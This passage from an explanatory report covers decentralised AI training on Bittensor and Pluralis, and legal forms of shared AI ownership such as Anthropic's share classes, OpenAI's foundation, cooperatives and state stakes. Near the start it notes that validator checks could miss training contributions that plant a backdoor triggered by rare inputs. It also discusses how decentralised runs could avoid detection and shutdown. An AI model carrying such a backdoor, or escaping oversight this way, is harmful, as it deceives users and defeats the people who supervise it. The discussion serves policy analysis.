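3. For some of the submissions, the validator measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after it applies the corrections.
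4. It repeats this with text from the participant's own assignment and with other text. If the corrections help more with the other text, the participant probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.
5. The validator combines the scores with the participant's record and picks up to 20 submissions for the average. It scales them so that no participant can dominate with unusually large corrections.

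On average, 24 participants submitted corrections in each round and the validator used 17. The organisers kept more participants than they needed so that others could replace those who dropped out.

These checks reward corrections that make the model better at predicting text. They would probably miss a participant whose corrections also planted a backdoor, especially if the backdoor affected only rare inputs. Scaling the corrections limits what one participant can do in a round, but someone could take part in many rounds or under several names.

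Pluralis relied more on controlling the process. Its admission software checked each contributor's program and assigned their machine to a block. A machine that joined with outdated weights received updates for 400 steps, then ran 100 practice steps before its work counted. Contributors sent in their weights, but only Pluralis' own machines averaged them, so a contributor who left suddenly couldn't disrupt the averaging. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

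### Tokens instead of earnings

Covenant's contributors earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into projects called subnets. Bittensor regularly issues new tokens, and BlockEden.xyz (2025) explains that subnets receive more of them if they attract more investment from token holders. A contributor's pay therefore depends on the validator's rating of how useful the work is and on how much investment the subnet attracts, not on whether anyone pays to use the model.

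Covenant AI published the weights under the Apache licence, so contributors have no more rights to the model than anyone else. None of these projects seems to have paid contributors from a model's earnings. As Long and colleagues argue, paying them this way would require a model that contributors can't copy. Pluralis' software already records how much computing each contributor supplies, which could be used to divide revenue, but there is no revenue yet.

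The contributors' position also depends on who runs the network. In April 2026, a month after completing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and cutting off new tokens to Covenant's subnets. Steeves replied that he has no power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Bittensor's token lost about 15 per cent of its value within two hours of Covenant's announcement, so contributors lost part of any earnings they still held in tokens.

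Three people managed the approval of upgrades to Bittensor, regardless of who is right about Steeves. Steeves then proposed to tie ownership of a subnet to how long its owners commit their tokens and to let investors back another team to manage it. This would give more power to investors but not to people who contribute only computing.

Steeves also helped to build Teutonic, the training project that replaced Covenant's. It is a contest in which each participant takes the current best model, trains it alone and submits the result. The new version replaces the old one if it predicts a sample of text better by a set margin. Under the rules at its launch in April, the current winner received all of the subnet's new tokens, TAO Daily reports. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 challenges in 70 days, of which 203 succeeded. Participants also paid for the training behind the 1,960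 failed challenges, which earned nothing under the launch rules.

The contest produced a model with 8.6 billion weights that scored 75 per cent on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B, which is about eight times its size. But participants chose their own training data, and the documentation does not identify the datasets used in the contest or establish whether they included test questions.

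### Harder to find and to stop

Governments can oversee AI training more easily when it takes place in a few huge data centres. Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training could make runs harder to detect and leave nobody able to shut them down. A developer could also use the same methods to split a large run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a job below the legal threshold. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates only about once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could vary the timing.

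So far the runs are too small for this to matter much. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and less than a hundredth of California's threshold. But a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could pass the EU's threshold in under two months.

Supporters reply that concentration is dangerous too, and that cheap models under collective ownership would make people and countries less dependent on a few companies. Hospitals or carmakers could also contribute to training without handing their data to anyone. In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center conceded that training at the largest scale remains concentrated, but argued that the alternatives don't have to match the leading models to be worthwhile.

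This argument is persuasive for uses that don't need the best model. It is weaker as an answer to the concentration of power, because a model three years behind puts little pressure on the leading companies. If decentralised projects caught up, they would put serious pressure on those companies, but the problem of oversight would also become much more serious.

For now, a government that wanted to stop one of these runs could approach a company that the run depends on. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage from a single company, Cloudflare, and Pluralis could have refused to admit anyone. Both Pluralis and Macrocosmos want to remove such central controls. Doing so would also make it harder for a company to overrule its contributors. Regulators would then need the contributors to be able to stop a run and to agree on when to do it.

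## Legal forms of shared ownership

Contributors who want to decide together when to stop a training run, or to share what a model earns, need an organisation with rules for voting, paying and leaving. They can choose from several legal forms, or combine them:

| Form | Who decides | Who earns | Who can leave | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Whoever holds most of the votes, often the founders | Shareholders | Any shareholder, by selling | Investors |
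| Foundation or trust control | Trustees or the foundation's board | Investors, and the foundation if it owns shares | Investors, by selling | Investors, sometimes donors |
| Member cooperative | Members, often with one vote each | Members, usually through lower prices or refunds | Members, who may get back only what they paid in | Members |
| Consortium of institutions or states | The members' delegates | Members, mostly by using what they built | Members, after giving notice | Members' budgets |
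| State shareholding or public wealth fund | A government or commission | The treasury or residents | No individual | Taxpayers, or the existing shareholders if the state takes shares as a tax |
| Commons with rules | The users | The users | Any user | Users, volunteers and grant-givers |

### Hansmann on owners who disagree

Most large companies belong to the people who supply their capital, but the law doesn't require this. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why some firms belong to investors and others to their customers, workers or suppliers. Each of these groups can either own the firm or deal with it by contract, and both have costs. Hansmann's theory is that the cheapest arrangement tends to survive. The owners will be the group j with the lowest value of

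Oⱼ + Σ Kᵢⱼ

where Oⱼ is what it costs group j to own the firm, and Kᵢⱼ is what it costs each other group i to deal with a firm that j owns. If a monopoly overcharges its customers, for example, their K is high, and they may do better to own it themselves.

The burdens of ownership include supervising managers, bearing risk and making decisions together. Hansmann gives particular weight to joint decision-making. Investors may disagree about strategy, but nearly all want a higher return. Dairy farmers who deliver the same product to the same plant also want much the same thing, and farmers' cooperatives are common.

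The possible owners of a large AI model have less in common. Suppose a start-up, a school authority and a hospital own one together and have money for a bigger model, lower prices or more safety tests. They rank these as follows:

- start-up: bigger model, lower prices, more tests;
- school authority: lower prices, more tests, bigger model;
- hospital: more tests, bigger model, lower prices.

A bigger model beats lower prices by two votes to one, lower prices beat more tests, and more tests beat a bigger model. Each option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

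Hansmann's sum includes only the costs to people who deal with the firm. A dangerous model could also harm people who never use it, and investors have little reason to take those people into account. Supporters of shared ownership can therefore accept that ownership by investors costs the least and still argue that someone else should have a say.

### How Anthropic divides its votes

Anthropic listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) calls it the biggest listing ever. The shares on offer were only a little over 5 per cent of the company.

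Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy one:

| Class | Main holders | Share in profits | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, for all holders together |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | No vote, except where the law requires one |
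| F (a single share) | A company of the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees | No | Votes on certain protections |

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, the seven hold roughly 9 per cent of the company's value at the offer price but more than half of the general vote. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, put the stake of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, at only about 2 per cent before the listing. Selling more shares to the public doesn't weaken the founders' majority. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share of the vote is split in the same proportion as the votes of Class A holders. That share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

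The trust limits the founders' power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders in practice fill the other three seats through the general vote. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who helped design the trust, said that the trust's power over the board would grow with time. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors first formed a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

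Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms, and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't order the company to withdraw a model, but they can replace directors who refuse to withdraw it.

This does divide power, but only between seven founders and at most five trustees. Users, data contributors and the public elect neither group. Amazon and Google hold 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the shares but have no general vote. Both also supply Anthropic with computing power. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

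### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company and owns a large part of it. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the foundation's stake at 26 per cent and Microsoft's at 27 per cent, but only the foundation appoints the board.

At the end of 2025, the foundation held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If that equity was 26 per cent of OpenAI, the whole company was worth about $540 billion. The 26 per cent figure therefore seems to date from around the restructuring of October 2025. Any new shares OpenAI has sold to investors since then would have reduced the foundation's percentage.

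IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report, calls the OpenAI Foundation the richest charity in the United States. In 2025 the foundation gave away about $41 million, or 0.025 per cent of its assets at the end of that year. It has approved another $1 billion in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million of it. The public has so far received very little compared with the value of the foundation's stake in OpenAI, though the foundation had little time to spend its new wealth in 2025 and can't give away shares as easily as cash.

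A foundation that owns shares also has a conflict of interest. If its directors delay a profitable model because it seems unsafe, they reduce the money available for charity. Anthropic's trustees avoid this conflict because the trust has no claim on profits, but this also leaves the trust with no money to give to charity.

Formal control may also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff.

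*Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's set of options for making AI companies more democratic, recommends stronger ways to protect a company's purpose. One is a golden share, which lets an outside organisation block specified violations of the company's mission. Another is a perpetual purpose trust, like the clothing company Patagonia's. The Collective Intelligence Project accepts that investors are wary of such trusts, which could make it hard for a new AI company to raise money. If the company waits until it is established to set one up, its investors may by then be powerful enough to refuse.

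### Visa, the Associated Press and AI cooperatives

Competitors sometimes own infrastructure together because none of them trusts another to own it alone. Visa began as BankAmericard, a product of Bank of America. The Collective Intelligence Project describes how Dee Hock, Visa's founder, persuaded the bank to transfer it to a new company owned by the banks that used it. Other banks had good reason to want this, since otherwise their card business would have depended on a rival.

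Shared ownership later became a legal risk. The member banks competed for customers but belonged to an association that set the fees which merchants indirectly paid. Merchants sued, arguing that this restricted competition, and in 2003 Visa agreed to pay $2 billion to settle one case. Visa listed on the stock exchange in 2008, after most of its regional organisations had merged to make decisions faster. The listing allowed it to present itself as an independent company instead of a club of banks. It also raised nearly $18 billion, part of which Visa set aside for lawsuits. Mastercard, which banks had also owned, had listed two years earlier.

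A cooperative of rival AI companies could face similar lawsuits if it set prices or decided who could use a model. A cooperative of users would face less risk, especially if its members didn't compete with one another.

American newspapers founded the Associated Press (AP) in the 1840s to share the cost of gathering news, and it is still a cooperative. The Collective Intelligence Project credits this structure with making the AP trusted across political lines. Members could once make it hard for a local rival to join, until the US Supreme Court ruled against this under competition law in 1945. Members can also leave, and in 2024 the newspaper chains Gannett and McClatchy said they would stop using most AP material, partly to save money.

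The Associated Press has probably lasted as a cooperative because its members want similar things and pay for them year by year. An AI developer run as a cooperative would have to spend far more before it had anything to offer its members.

AI cooperatives exist, but on a much smaller scale. READ-COOP, a European cooperative owned by archives, libraries, universities and individuals, has run Transkribus since 2019. Transkribus uses AI to turn handwritten historical documents into searchable text. The cooperative's members have a common purpose, and public research money had already paid for much of Transkribus's early development.

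Other cooperatives share control of data instead of a model. Garrido-Merchán compares data cooperatives to credit unions, whose members pool their savings and own the institution. In Switzerland, members of the cooperative MIDATA decide which research projects may use their health data. A data cooperative could bargain with an AI developer for payment or a say in how the developer uses a model, but it has much less to bargain with once the developer has trained on the data.

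### States as co-owners

People who want governments to build AI together often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which twelve states founded in 1954. Each member contributes according to national income but has one vote on the council, regardless of how much it pays. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969, and return, as it did in 1983.

CERN publishes its results and has little to sell, so its members rarely need to fight over profits. A leading AI model, by contrast, could earn billions and help an army plan attacks, so the members of an AI consortium would have to agree on who could use it and for what. A member that left might also take valuable knowledge with it.

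Intelsat is a closer commercial comparison. Governments created it in 1964 to operate communications satellites, and each member's investment and voting power depended largely on how much it used them. This matched payment with benefit, but it gave the United States a majority of the votes at first. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then it had more than 140 member countries and faced private competitors that could act faster, and the United States had passed a law restricting its access to the US market unless it privatized.

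An AI consortium would also have to choose between equal votes and votes weighted by financial contribution or use. The country that pays most may refuse to join under equal votes, because it could lose every important decision. Weighted votes may leave small countries with little more influence than customers.

Switzerland avoided this problem by keeping its model national. Two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. These institutions decide how to develop it, taxpayers cover much of the cost, and people everywhere can use it for free. Swiss residents have no direct vote on which questions it refuses to answer, but they can influence the institutions through elections and public budgets.

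Training Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is more than ten times the number used to train Covenant-72B, the largest completed decentralised run, but only about an eightieth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a useful large model, but not that they can match the leading companies.

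### A public stake in existing companies

A government could also take shares in today's leading AI companies. In June 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* that the shares would go into a fund worth nearly $7 trillion, overseen by an independent commission. The commission could block company decisions that harm the public, according to McNeal (2026) in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. The public would therefore gain some control over the companies as well as a right to income from them.

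McNeal reports an initial dividend of 5 per cent, or about $1,000 for each person in the United States. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, so these payments would use nearly all the dividend. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that Sanders also wants money for housing and other public needs, which would have to come from higher returns.

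It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Anthropic, for example, makes a loss by standard accounting rules and needs its money for computing power. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to borrow or sell shares. If it sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares every year, it would have about half of them left after 14 years.

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain too much control over AI companies and an incentive never to let them fail. A government that pays voters from AI profits may also hesitate to block a dangerous model if blocking it would cut the payments. The commission's independence would help only if politicians couldn't easily replace its members.

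A fund with non-voting shares would reduce the first danger, but the government would still depend on AI profits, and the fund would not meet Sanders's aim of shifting power to the public. The state could also buy shares gradually instead of taking them, which would be less likely to deter future investors but would cost taxpayers far more.

Anthropic has announced a voluntary alternative, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5 per cent of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Lichtenberg gives the initial holding as 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

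The public does not own the fund, which is a wholly owned subsidiary, and the fund's shares have no general vote. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it had not disclosed who would oversee it or benefit from it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Someone who loses their job to AI might receive money from the fund but would have no right to it.

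### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

In a commons, the users make the rules. Elinor Ostrom found eight conditions that long-lasting commons tend to meet. A set of downloadable weights meets fewer of them than a shared computing centre could:

| Condition | Downloadable weights | Shared computing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | No, because anyone can take a copy | Yes, because only members get accounts |
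| Rules that suit local conditions and link use to contribution | Difficult, because users owe nothing | Possible, for example by giving processor time in return for money or work |
| Users can help change the rules | Only for future versions, if the project gives them a vote | Possible |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Unable to see private copies | Able to check the centre's logs |
| Penalties that increase with the offence | Weak, because nobody can take a copy back | Warnings, then less time, then suspension |
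| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Possible within the project, but not with unknown users | Possible |
| The government respects the group's right to organise | Usually | Usually, though public funders may impose their own rules |
| Smaller groups work within larger ones | Possible, for example with a group for each language | Possible, for example with universities in a national network |

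Sharing computing power differs from sharing model weights mainly because computing power gets used up. A processor that trains one member's model for an hour can't train another's during that hour, so members have to divide its time. Users can copy weights without depleting them, unlike fishers, who can exhaust a lake's fish.

Somebody still has to pay for hosting, documentation, repairs and the next version. Garrido-Merchán draws on work by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, who treat knowledge as a commons partly because its upkeep requires scarce labour and equipment. Free riders don't damage an existing open-weight model, but too few users may pay to fund its successor. A project could collect contributions before training begins, or give contributors the new version first. It could also rely on public money, as Apertus does.

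Some parts of AI development suit collective work better than others. Garrido-Merchán cites the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued that volunteers can outperform companies when a job splits into small pieces that are easy to combine. Volunteers can write test questions or correct translations this way. A large training run needs expensive, closely coordinated hardware, so it fits Benkler's description less well.

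In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has built speech recognition for the Māori language with recordings from its community. It keeps control of the recordings, and its licence requires that uses benefit Māori people. Te Hiku meets the condition on clear limits because it doesn't publish everything openly. This also leaves outsiders less to inspect, so a community that wants both control and transparency may need to give auditors special access.

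### Who owns the weights, and who is liable

Copyright may not cover weights, and patents may protect a training method but not usually the resulting weights. Trade secret law is more promising for a closed model if the owners take reasonable steps to keep the weights secret. If the weights leak, its protection against strangers using copies probably won't last long.

Co-owners might not have joint control of a model even when their ownership is undisputed. Under American copyright law, each co-owner of a work can normally use it, and let others use it, without the other owners' consent, as long as they share the profits. British law requires all the co-owners to consent. Members of an international project could therefore have different rights to the same model unless they agreed on those rights in a contract.

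Usually, one organisation holds whatever rights exist in the model, and the members hold rights in that organisation. Its rules can require a vote before anyone retrains, licenses or sells the model. A member who leaves can sell or return their share without taking the weights, but preventing members from taking the weights requires technical controls.

A separate organisation also protects members if the model causes harm. Under American law, people who run a business together for profit can become partners without meaning to, and each partner may be liable for all of the business's debts. In 2023, a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that holders of a blockchain project's voting tokens were its partners. People who train a model together and receive voting tokens could face the same argument. In a company or a limited-liability cooperative, they would normally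 risk only what they had paid in.

Limited liability shifts risk from a cooperative's members to the people its model injures. If the cooperative has few assets, a victim may win in court and collect almost nothing, so the members should have to buy insurance or build up a reserve. National courts generally can't hear cases against international organisations such as CERN, so a treaty setting up an AI consortium of this kind would need to give victims another way to claim compensation.

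People whose work went into the training data usually own no part of the model. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors. The settlement covered pirated copies of their books and gave them no share in Claude. The judge had ruled earlier that the training itself was lawful.

Dividing a model's income among individual authors would give most of them very little. If a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus's developers did, and paid the people who wrote them $1 billion a year in proportion to length, a 100,000-word novel would earn its author about $9 a year. Weighting payments by quality would help some authors, but there is no accepted way to measure how much one book contributes to a model. Supporters of shared ownership could instead argue for collective rights, such as seats on a board or money for libraries.

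### Money and speed

Even with suitable owners and clear rules, a model can cost too much. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has committed, through leases and other contracts, to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. CERN's yearly budget, by comparison, is less than $2 billion. Anthropic could raise so much because investors expect a share of its future profits and can sell their shares at any time. A cooperative that offers neither will find it much harder to attract investors.

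To raise $70 billion, a cooperative would need $70,000 from each of a million members, or $140 from each of 500 million. The smaller amount is less than many people pay for a year's subscription to a chatbot. But a new cooperative would need the money before it had a model to offer, and its members could lose all of it. Hundreds of millions of members would also struggle to supervise its managers, as small shareholders do in a listed company.

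How much harm slow decisions do depends on what the owners vote on. Members of a cooperative don't have to vote on urgent repairs any more than shareholders do. They can elect a board, which hires managers to act within agreed limits and report afterwards. But a vote on whether to buy billions of dollars' worth of processors takes time, which gives investor-owned rivals an advantage when the decision is urgent.

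Supporters reply that speed isn't always a benefit, especially if companies release models before testing them properly. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that other forms of governance can make long-term planning easier and increase public trust. It suggests giving a board seat to employees, or to a council of experts and members of the public, but warns that employees with valuable shares won't necessarily act in the public interest.

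The Collective Intelligence Project proposes that different groups own different layers of AI. For example, a public institution could train a general model, and a cooperative of hospitals could adapt it for medicine and rent the computing power. The hospitals would need far less money than Anthropic does and would agree on more than a mixed group of owners would. But they would still depend on the institution for the next version of the general model, so they would want a contract guaranteeing access to it, or a seat on the body that decides how to train it.
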